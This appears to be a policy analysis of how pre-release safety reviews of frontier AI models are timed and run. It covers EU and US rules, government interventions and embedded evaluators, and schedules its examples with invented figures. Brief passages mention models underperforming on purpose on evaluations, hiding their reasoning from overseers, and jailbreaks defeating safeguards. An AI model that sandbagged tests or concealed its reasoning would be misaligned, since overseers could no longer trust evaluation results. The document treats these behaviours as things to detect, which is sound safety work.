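Finally, economists who study drugs have decades of sales figures, approval dates and hospital records. Frontier models have no comparable record of serious faults and the harm they caused, so *p* and *H* are still mostly guesses. Developers could estimate *T* from their own reviews if they recorded the day on which testers found each serious fault. If testers found half the faults within ten days, *T* would be about two weeks (10/ln 2 ≈ 14 days). The true value would be higher if the reviews ended before testers had found all the serious faults.

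## Review periods set by laws, codes and governments

Governments and standard-setters have published figures for how long a review should take, most of which describe how long testers should have access to the model. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States makes a developer wait a fixed number of days after an evaluation finds no problems. A plan that adds the testers' access period to the company's own testing time will delay the release unnecessarily.

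### Europe's 20 business days

The EU's AI Act places extra binding duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

According to an appendix to that chapter, which miclchen quotes, "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with weapons. Outside testers in the documented cases had less than these four weeks, between three working days and three weeks.

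AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluations, gives the same figure, but only for "substantially novel systems". It says evaluators of these systems often need at least 20 business days for the various stages of their work. A minor upgrade would not fit that description, but the Code's wording could still cover it.

The 20 days are for evaluators to do their work, so this period delays a release only if testing and processing take longer than the other launch work.

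The word "most" also allows shorter tests. According to the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the depth of scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and developers need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. Developers must normally bring in independent evaluators, but the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists exceptions for models that the developer has already shown to be comparably safe and for developers that cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could reward poor planning, since a company that starts looking a week before launch will struggle to find anyone.

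Under the Code's one fixed deadline, a signatory must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. A company with a framework already in force will usually have confirmed it long before then, so the deadline mainly affects a company's first release under the Code.

Developers must also complete a full risk assessment before launch. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that before release they must submit a Model Report covering the risks, the safeguards and any external evaluations. The Code does not require the regulator to approve that report before launch.

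### Thirty days in the United States

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the ceremony. The Next Web reports that he was concerned the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". He signed a revised version on 2 June.

The main change from the draft order to the signed one was the time limit. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The Next Web calls the draft's 90 days a mandatory review, while BGR calls them a maximum, so it is unclear how strict the draft was.

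The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides with the help of a classified test of cyber skills. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order states that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, and *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) explains that the government gets no power to approve or block a launch.

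This early access should therefore last at most 30 days, and agencies may need less time, judging by CAISI's one-week tests of two Claude Opus models. But the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public waits after that.

That second wait can matter more than the first, as it did for GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes a Sam Altman post saying that OpenAI had planned an open launch for 26 June but switched to a limited preview at the government's request. It also cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed a day later. This fits OpenAI's account better than Forkast's claim that the government had cleared the model on 26 June. If everything else was ready on 26 June, as Altman's post implies,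 the request delayed the release by 13 days. This is a rare case in which outsiders can estimate the release delay itself.

The agencies had not finished their framework when this happened. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on such sharing would affect testing by UK AISI.

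A developer that may have a covered model should probably plan for the agencies to take the full 30 days, but overlap that period with its own testing. For example, if a company needs 25 days for its own review and gives the government access on the first day, the agencies' review adds at most five days. If the company waits for its own results before contacting the agencies, their review could add 30 days.

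### State laws and the September accord

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require disclosure but impose no waiting period. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls them transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported both laws.

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September adds checks but, again, no waiting period. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord names no common auditor or standard test method. The checks could become binding later, since *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the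 accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

| Rule | Period | Place in a release plan |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety framework | Confirmed at least 2 weeks before launch | A fixed date, usually met well in advance |
| EU Code, evaluation | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | Testing time that can overlap with other work |
| EU Code, Model Report | Before release | A document to finish, with no set wait |
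| US executive order | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary government access that can overlap with other tests |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No waiting period | Disclosure |
| September accord | No waiting period | Internal controls and outside audits |

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also interrupt access to a model after its release. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, which had published the models' system card three days earlier, responded by disabling both models for all customers.

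The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 and calls the government's action a "chaotic" ban on its use by foreigners. Such a ban can also shut out Americans, because online providers rarely know their users' nationalities and switching the model off for everyone may be the only quick way to comply.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the restrictions to security fears. The Center for American Progress accepts that they may have been legitimate, but notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and argues that the administration has not earned the benefit of the doubt. Without a published standard, outsiders can't check whether the restricted models crossed a threshold that other companies' models did not.

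Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the public was without a Fable model for at most 81 days. Even a much shorter interruption would have lasted longer than most recorded testing windows.

A longer review inside Anthropic might not have prevented the shutdown, because the government acted on its own judgement of the risk. Earlier government access might have helped by revealing the disagreement before customers had the models. That is a good reason for a developer to use the voluntary 30 days even when its own tests find nothing.

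It also makes the arrangement less voluntary. When Trump signed the order, the Foundation for American Innovation argued that it created an involuntary licensing system, and the foundation later considered the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases proof. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) also notes that the government shaped the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks. Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a pattern, and export controls are a separate power from the order. But any company that saw what happened to Anthropic had a reason to agree when the government asked it to limit a launch. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules, which is harder to plan for than a fixed wait.

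### Proposals for mandatory testing

In his June essay, Amodei proposes replacing voluntary testing with a legal requirement. Developers would have to let a qualified third party test any model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

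On 30 November, he again called for mandatory testing, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. This time he also wanted to block the training of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Blocking training would address harm before release, which a rule covering only launches cannot do.

A mandatory system would need a new law. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration could not have created a permit system without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It calls two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts at some of this.

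Court review may come too late to help a developer. If a court takes three months to overturn a wrongful block, a model that would have led for seven weeks, the median, will have lost its lead. A law could instead set a short deadline for the government's decision and let the developer release the model if the government misses it. However, American drug approvals suggest that regulators facing such deadlines rush the hardest cases.

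### Capture, queues and rivals abroad

Large companies may end up shaping the rules to suit themselves. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers had read the unpublished federal framework, while open-source developers had largely not seen it. A company that knows the tests can prepare months ahead, whereas a newcomer learns about them when its model is ready. Publishing the procedure would remove most of this advantage, and the government could still keep the dangerous test questions secret.

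The government can abuse the process too. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including limits on what a model may output. Amodei proposes restricting the blocking power to the four risks and adding protections against political favouritism. Those limits would help only if someone outside the administration could enforce them.

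Models can also be delayed by a queue for review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has two teams, each review takes four weeks, and developers submit 36 models a year. The teams can finish 26 a year, so after one year ten models are waiting, and a newly submitted one waits about 20 weeks before testing starts. A third team would raise capacity to 39 a year and stop the backlog from growing.

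The EU Code's drafters assumed that the safety chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the AI Act's computing-power threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Worried about staffing, they wanted the EU's AI safety unit expanded to 100 people. A staff shortage there does not delay launches, because developers do not need the unit's permission. Under Amodei's proposal, a shortage could delay them. He expects a surge of AI-designed medicines to overload drug regulators, which already take seven to eight years over a typical drug candidate. Authorising several private testers would add capacity, but testers who compete for developers' business may be reluctant to fail a model.

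Foreign rivals could gain from any delay. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the June restrictions threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and export models. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A four-week review would equal 8 to 15% of that lead, and the loss would not grow with each release if development continued during reviews. But a 20-week queue before the review would bring the delay to nearly all of a six-month lead, so the objection is much stronger against an understaffed agency than against testing itself.

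Foreign customers can plan around a four-week review, but they have good reason to avoid a supplier whose government may cut off access three days after launch.

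## Planning a review that adds days instead of months

How long a review delays a release depends largely on how much review work remains when the model is final. The people who plan the review mostly determine that amount well beforehand.

### The same work in 55 days or nine

The table below lists the steps of a hypothetical review, with invented numbers. The last column shows how late each kind of testing could finish without delaying the rest, if all four start on the same day.

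| Step | Business days | Spare days |
|---|---|---|
| Automated suites | 3 | 17 |
| Expert red-teaming | 15 | 5 |
| External testing | 20 | 0 |
| Safeguard tests | 10 | 10 |
| Report | 5 | – |
| Decision | 2 | – |

These steps take 55 business days, or 11 weeks, if done one after another. Three changes to the plan shorten the wait without removing any steps. The cost estimates use the invented figure from earlier, $20 million for each week of delay.

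| Plan | Days from final model to decision | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in series | 55 | $220 million |
| Four kinds of testing in parallel | 27 | $108 million |
| The same, starting 15 days before the model is final | 12 | $48 million |
| The same, with most of the report written during testing | 9 | $36 million |

In the last plan, external testing has five days left when the model becomes final. The developer's staff spend three of those days repeating the most important tests on the final version. After external testing ends, they need two days to finish the report, and the executives need two more to decide. Counting days from when the model is final, the formula for release delay has *s* = −15, *T* = 20, *P* = 4 and *L* = 0, which gives nine days. If engineers need six days after the model is final to prepare the launch anyway, the review delays the release by only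 three.

Starting two days earlier would save two more days. Starting even earlier would save nothing more, because the retest has to wait for the final model, so the delay would stay at 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 days.

In the short plan, safeguard tests can run ten days late without delaying the decision, but each day lost in external testing delays it by a day, so the person in charge should check on the external testers first. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to allow time for unexpected findings and for consulting experts. If one review in four needs five extra days, the average wait rises only from 9 days to 10.25, but a company that has announced a launch for the ninth day will miss that date a quarter of the time.

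### Writing the decision rule first

Before testing starts, the developer should write down which score counts as reaching a threshold, how hard testers will try to raise the score, and what follows from each outcome. In the first section's example, the threshold was 60% on a set of laboratory questions. A rule for that test might read:

- If the top of the margin of error is below 60% and the score has stopped rising, the result is clean.
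- If the margin of error includes 60%, or the score is still rising, testers get up to five more days.
- In all other cases, including a score that is still unsettled after those five days, the developer treats the model as having reached the threshold.

Model A scores 35%, give or take 5 points, and passes at once. Model B scores 55%, give or take 6 points, and its score is still rising, so it gets the extra days of review. Without a rule, the staff would have to argue about Model B after seeing its score, with the launch approaching.

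Some developers also preregister their tests, according to the Forum. Before they begin, they document the research questions, protocol, scoring, statistics and format of the results. This makes it harder to search for a favourable result or adjust the criteria afterwards, and it gives others time to criticise the method. The drawback, the Forum says, is that the science is young and testers often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it. If they could not change the plan, they would have to count results from a flawed test.

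A compromise is to allow changes but record the date and reason for each, require approval from someone who isn't responsible for the launch, and report the score with and without the change. The change doesn't matter much if both scores lead to the same decision, but the executives need to know if the decisions would differ.

Thresholds need precise wording because people can read the same evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other confidential data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement didn't delay a release because METR published its review months later. In a review with two days set aside for the decision,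 the same disagreement could hold up a launch for weeks. A developer can reduce this risk by asking its outside reviewers, before testing, which results they would count as crossing the threshold.

### Testing before the model is finished

Starting tests before the model is final gives testers more time without lengthening the delay. With the two-week detection time from the earlier examples, 20 business days of testing have an 86% chance of finding a serious fault. If testing started only when the model was final, a nine-day delay would leave five days for testing after allowing time for the report and decision, and the chance would fall to 39%.

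The comparison holds only if the fault already exists in the checkpoint. If the last weeks of training introduce it, testers have only the final five days, and their chance of finding it is 39% under either plan. Early testing is therefore much better at finding faults that come from a model's general abilities than faults that come from late changes.

Some harm can happen before release, so the Forum suggests testing earlier for autonomy, deception and skills especially useful to sophisticated attackers, who might steal the weights. Tests for misuse by people with few resources can come closer to launch, because these people usually need wide access to the model.

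To use a checkpoint's score, the developer has to allow for what the model will still learn. A simple rule is that the checkpoint passes if

checkpoint score + margin of error + expected later gain < threshold.

The developer could estimate how much the score will rise after the checkpoint by using the largest rise between a similar checkpoint and the final version in its previous models. Suppose that rise was 8 points and the checkpoint score has a margin of error of 5 points. A checkpoint that scores 35% could then reach 48% in the final version, well below a 60% threshold. One that scores 50% could reach 63%, so the developer should plan a full test of the final model and book the experts now.

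Past gains don't reliably predict future ones if the developer has changed its training methods. The Forum considers the prediction of capabilities an immature science, and notes that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model that hasn't been fine-tuned. A developer using a new method should allow a larger margin, or rely only on checkpoints from the last stage of training. It will also spend some staff time and computing power on versions it never releases, but this work doesn't keep customers waiting.

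Quick measurements during training, which the Forum calls leading indicators, can also help with planning. Developers compare benchmark scores, or how well the model predicts scientific text, with the trend from earlier models, and a few have begun building dashboards for this. Some also give partial credit on hard tasks, because a model that completes four of six steps is much closer to succeeding than one that completes none, even though both fail. If scores jump suddenly, the review team knows weeks ahead that it will need more than the routine tests. An unexpectedly low score is also worth checking, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

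### Parallel work, machines and experts

Running tests in parallel requires more people and computing power at once. The four kinds of testing in the example take 48 days in total, so finishing them in 20 requires an average of 2.4 teams working at the same time. For a large developer, this probably costs little compared with weeks of lost sales. A small developer may have only one team that can do both the red-teaming and the safeguard tests, and those two alone would take that team 25 days.

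Testers working in parallel also can't learn as much from one another. Red-teamers do better if they know where the automated suites found something odd. If they use three of the spare days to wait for the automated results, they finish on day 18, still before the external testers.

Automated tests work well for questions that the developer asks about every model. The Forum estimates that comparing a model with older ones, mostly through automated benchmarks, takes days. Testing whether a model has a skill that attackers lack takes a few days to a couple of weeks when the model is near a threshold, and longer if the first findings need more investigation. Developers can save some of this time by running part of a benchmark first and the rest only if the score is close to a level of concern.

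A fast suite is only useful if its tests are good. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. A good suite must also include innocent requests that could end badly, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Staff should build and check these tests between releases, when nobody is waiting for the results.

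Experts can then concentrate on the answers that automated grading can't settle. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an automated grader marks 2,000 answers as harmless, 150 as harmful and 50 as unclear. An expert should read the 50 unclear answers and also a random sample of the harmless ones, because the grader may have missed some harmful ones. If the expert reads 100 of these and finds no harm, the share of harmful answers among all 2,000 is probably below 3% (the 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size), which still allows for up to 60 missed answers. Reading 300 would lower the limit to about 1%, or 20 answers. Whether that is worth two more days of an expert's time depends on how much harm one missed answer could do.

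### Retesting the final model

A developer that tests early versions of a model needs to repeat some tests on the final version, because the earlier results are for a model it isn't going to release. Repeating every test would cancel the benefit of starting early, so developers usually retest only what changed. However, staff may not know which behaviors changed. For example, someone reading a list of the changes in the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably not have thought to test for flattery.

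A safer approach is for staff to rerun all the automated suites on the final model, which takes three days in the example, and have experts retest only the areas where a score has changed. Staff should always repeat the refusal tests, because late training can weaken refusals.

Some scores will change by chance. If staff rerun 40 suites and investigate every change that would happen by luck less than 5% of the time, they will investigate two suites on average even when the model is the same. A 1% limit reduces the average to 0.4 suites, but staff will miss more small but real changes. If each investigation takes half a day, false alarms at the 5% limit will take up about one day of an expert's time, which is reasonable for most models.

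A retest can also go wrong if the version tested as final turns out not to be final. METR had to count most of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from the day OpenAI warned METR about a bug. Each result should include the exact identifier of the version tested, and any later change to that version should restart the three days.

### Access for outside testers

External testing takes the longest in the example, so delays in arranging it add the most to the wait. Contracts, accounts, security checks and a version of the model without refusals can all be ready before the first checkpoint. If testers get access ten days late because a contract is unsigned, the wait grows from nine days to 19.

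The developer should also calculate how much use of the model the testers need. To repeat METR's 2025 task suite, with its maximum of 5.44 billion tokens, within the three-day retest, running day and night, testers would need

5.44 billion ÷ (3 × 1,440 minutes) ≈ 1.3 million tokens a minute.

If the cap is one million, as in the earlier example, raising it by a third is simpler than moving the launch.

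Publication terms can also cause delay. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries Reuters reporting, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to the risk. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. If the developer and the reviewer leave these terms unsettled until the findings arrive, legal negotiations may continue after the rest of the review is finished.

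Early access has drawbacks. More people see an unfinished model, and testers may report faults that the developer was about to fix anyway. Signatories of the European code should also find out in advance whether days spent on a checkpoint count towards the code's 20 business days of evaluation, because testers in the example spend 15 of their 20 days on versions that customers never use.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

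A developer can avoid most of these preparations by having outside evaluators permanently on site. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported at the end of November that Anthropic had begun doing this and proposed legally requiring it of frontier developers.

In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the arrangement's first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Its AI business, Faculty, is to test models, their alignment and their safeguards. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to employees directly. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR and named SecureBio as another evaluator.

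NDTV reports that METR's team of six has company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

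Other evaluators get less. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third, only METR in October | Similar to an employee's | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |

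Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture as having "employee-like access". In mid-October, SecureBio was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and did not yet have that access. Anthropic said only that it might expand SecureBio's access afterwards.

Embedded evaluators save time mainly because they don't have to start from nothing with each model. They already have accounts, know the training process and can ask a colleague when a score looks wrong. They can also check statements that METR previously had to take on trust, such as whether training put pressure on a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic has not published how many days this saves, and six people can't test every model in depth.

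The main weakness is limited independence. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic also chooses which evaluators to admit. Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff may become reluctant to disrupt a launch. Freedom to publish without the developer's approval helps protect the evaluators who have it from this pressure.

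Reviewers can also get less access than they were promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi extends his complaint about OpenAI's terms to Anthropic, and says both companies limit access because they have intellectual property to hide. He has a point about Anthropic, since a model's architecture can affect its risks.

An earlier METR project shows the value and limits of deep access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help others go faster. According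 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators and began well before them.

The investigation lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is as long as the whole review takes when its steps run one after another. If every launch had to wait for such a study, customers would miss much of a model's useful life. But this study examined the company rather than a single release, and could run while Anthropic went on working. Questions about how a developer trains and monitors its models belong in studies like this when they take a long time to answer. The review before launch can then cover what is new about one model.

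Anthropic also plans an experiment that could leave time for a short review. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to improve future models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Fourteen days normally include ten business days, so the nine-day review in the example would finish before Anthropic used the model in that research. The rule restricts internal research rather than sales, so it need not delay the model's release to customers.

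The same essay disclosed a delay of at least six weeks. Johnson describes it as a delay to a model's release, but Lotz reports that it applied to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The delay therefore doesn't show how long a safety evaluation takes, although it will probably push back the model's release.

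### Writing the report and making the decision

Staff can write much of the report before the last results arrive. The model description, methods, thresholds and empty tables can be ready when testing begins, and a preregistered plan already contains most of them. Each team then fills in its results as it finishes testing. In the example, this reduces the time needed to finish the report after testing from five days to two.

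Someone who has already written that the model poses little additional risk may discount a late result that suggests otherwise. Staff should therefore leave the conclusions blank until the retest is complete. It also helps if someone who did not run the tests reads the draft. The Forum mentions that some developers have dedicated reviewers who challenge the methods and look for other interpretations. These reviewers can start on the finished chapters during testing, so that only the last results are new to them in the final two days.

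One named person should make the decision, with a named substitute in case of illness or travel. The Forum notes that such decision-makers typically have the authority to stop a release. When several teams share responsibility, each can assume that another has checked the difficult part.

A deadline keeps clean results from waiting for approval, but it can also push people to approve hard cases, as it seems to have done in drug reviews. The developer can reduce this risk by counting the two days from the arrival of the last result, so that late results move the deadline. It can also decide beforehand that a model won't be released unless the executive approves it, which gives the executive a reason to decide promptly.

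If early results suggest little risk, some customers can get access before the decision. The Forum describes limited deployments that run alongside the remaining tests, such as access for trusted partners or a service with low usage limits. Some developers also apply stronger safeguards as a precaution while they continue testing. Limited deployment gives customers part of the benefit they would otherwise lose, but it is a poor choice when the remaining tests concern sudden, severe harm, because a few users may be enough to cause it.

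### When a smaller update can skip the full review

Developers release many updates that barely change what a model can do. A full review of each would waste experts' time and could create a growing backlog. All three leading developers have rules that let them release some updates without a full review.

Anthropic's current policy requires a separate published analysis only for a significantly more capable model. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, but includes incremental updates only if their capabilities rise more than expected. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since the summer of 2026, so these rules may change. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model.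 Later versions of the model need another only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

Words like "significantly" and "materially" leave the developer to decide whether its own update is minor, and a team that wants to launch next week has a reason to say it is. The developer can make this judgement more reliable by setting a numerical threshold in advance, such as a rise of 10 points on any dangerous-capability test.

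Comparing each update with the last model that had a full review catches gradual gains that a comparison with the previous update would miss. Suppose the last fully reviewed model scored 38% on the laboratory questions, and each of the next five updates adds 4 points. Each update stays within the 10-point limit when compared with the one before it, but the fifth scores 58%, just below the threshold of 60%. Compared with the fully reviewed model, the third update already exceeds the limit, with a rise of 12 points. Anthropic's rule has this advantage because the company compares a new model with those it has analysed rather than with the latest release.

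Benchmarks can also miss a new kind of ability. The Forum advises a separate assessment when a model gains one, such as using a computer, even if it scores lower on older tests. To spot these cases early, research and evaluation teams can go through planned training runs together and check how much computing power each will use, whether it involves a new method, and whether the model will handle new kinds of input or output. Developers can exempt small models that fall below a set limit on computing power, unless they are specialised, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

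The short review still has to test the model's behaviour, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. A sensible minimum is the automated suites, a day or two of conversation with the model by experienced testers, and a rule that a written objection from any tester triggers a closer look. In the invented schedule, the testing would take three days, since the conversations can run alongside the suites, and a brief report and decision would take perhaps two more. Launch preparation would still need a week, so the review would not delay the release.

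### How a good plan goes wrong

The most damaging mistake is to set the launch date before testing begins. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The week seems to have covered only the company's own tests for severe risks, since outside red-teamers had been working since March. A week may have been enough for that model, but a launch date is hard to move once staff have been told, and they then know which test result is expected.

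When the launch date is fixed, every delay in training also shortens the time for testing. Suppose the plan allows nine days between the final model and the launch, and training finishes six days late. That leaves three days, which is enough for the retest but not for the report or the decision. The warning sign is that the model's completion date slips while the launch date stays the same. A company can avoid this by announcing a date only after the retest, or by promising customers a launch month rather than an exact day.

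Testing on stale checkpoints is harder to spot because the report looks complete. Every test has a result, but some results come from a version several weeks older, and nobody has checked whether they still hold. Signs include scores without a version identifier, training that continues after the supposed final version, and a retest that staff shortened to make up time. The person who signs the report can ask for the date and model version of every result that the conclusion depends on.

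Findings can also pile up unread. If testers send in six findings a day and the staff who assess them can handle four, 40 will be waiting after 20 days. Clearing them would take another ten days, longer than the whole delay in the plan, so staff may be tempted to read only the findings with alarming titles. The review leader can prevent this by tracking the number of unread findings each day and moving staff from testing to assessment when it grows, because running fewer tests is better than ignoring some of the results.

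Developers can also change a threshold once they know the score, and outsiders cannot easily tell this from an ordinary revision. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* is about the May 2025 release of Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic used its third level of safeguards. In 2023 the company had promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third, including tests that would give early warning. The policy in force at the release did not include those detailed tests.

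Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels work, and that the current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. If the change dates from that revision, it came about seven months before the release, so it is not good evidence that Anthropic moved a threshold to suit a result. But the main list of changes on Anthropic's website didn't mention that the promise had been dropped, and readers could find this only in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page. A developer can avoid this suspicion by listing every change to a threshold with its date and reason. If somebody proposes a change after results come in, the developer can judge the current model by the old threshold and apply the new one starting with the next model.

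## What to do when the result is not clean

The nine-day review in the last section's plan works only if testers find nothing that the existing safeguards can't handle. If they do find something, or can't rule it out, the developer has to repair the model, strengthen its safeguards or limit who can use it. Most of the known waits of several months come from this work. Anthropic, for example, kept its Claude Mythos models from the public for about four months while it improved their safeguards against hacking. No model with clean results and known dates took longer than four weeks from an outside tester's first access to launch.

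Only a few such cases are public, and a company is more likely to announce a safety hold than an ordinary delay. But there is also a simple reason why repairs take longer than sign-off.

### Why repairs take months

Staff analyse a clean result once, but they may have to attempt a repair several times. They need to find the cause of the fault, change the model or its safeguards, and test the new version, which may fail too. If each attempt takes *c* weeks and passes with probability *q*, the average repair takes

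*c*/*q* weeks.

As an invented example, suppose staff need six weeks to build a classifier against one kind of misuse and two weeks to test it, and half of these attempts pass. The average repair then takes 8/0.5 = 16 weeks, compared with four business days to process a clean result in the plan from the last section. One time in eight, the first three attempts all fail, and the model is still not ready after 24 weeks.

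The formula overestimates the number of attempts if staff learn from each failure, and underestimates it if fixing one fault creates another. In both cases nobody knows at the start how many attempts it will take, which helps explain why developers announce holds without an end date.

A developer can shorten the wait by building safeguards before it needs them. If a suitable classifier already exists and only needs adjusting, each attempt at a repair might take two weeks instead of eight, and the average repair would take four weeks instead of 16.

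### Four responses compared

The developer can release the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution, release it only to selected users, postpone the release, or cancel it. In another invented example, a model would give customers $20 million of benefits a week, but with its existing safeguards it would cause $50 million of expected harm. Stronger safeguards would stop 90% of the harm but block 2% of legitimate use. Releasing the model only to selected users would provide 15% of the benefit and cause 2% of the harm.

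| Response | Weekly benefit | Weekly expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | $20 million | $50 million | −$30 million |
| Release with stronger safeguards | $19.6 million | $5 million | +$14.6 million |
| Limited release | $3 million | $1 million | +$2 million |
| Postpone or cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stronger safeguards are the best choice here if they stop at least 65% of the harm. Below that, limited release is better. The developer therefore has to know how well its safeguards work, and its tests may not be enough to establish this. If there is a one in three chance that someone finds a jailbreak that completely defeats the new safeguards, expected harm rises to $20 million a week, and releasing the model to everyone becomes slightly worse than not releasing it at all.

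The table doesn't show how long each response lasts. A developer can also move from one response to another, for example by releasing the model to selected users first, then to everyone once better safeguards are ready.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards in May 2025. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it couldn't rule this out. Obsolete reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said its modelling suggested that someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

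TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes the approach as "defense in depth", meaning several overlapping safeguards that may each be imperfect but together stop most threats. One layer is "constitutional classifiers", additional AI systems that scan users' questions and the model's answers.

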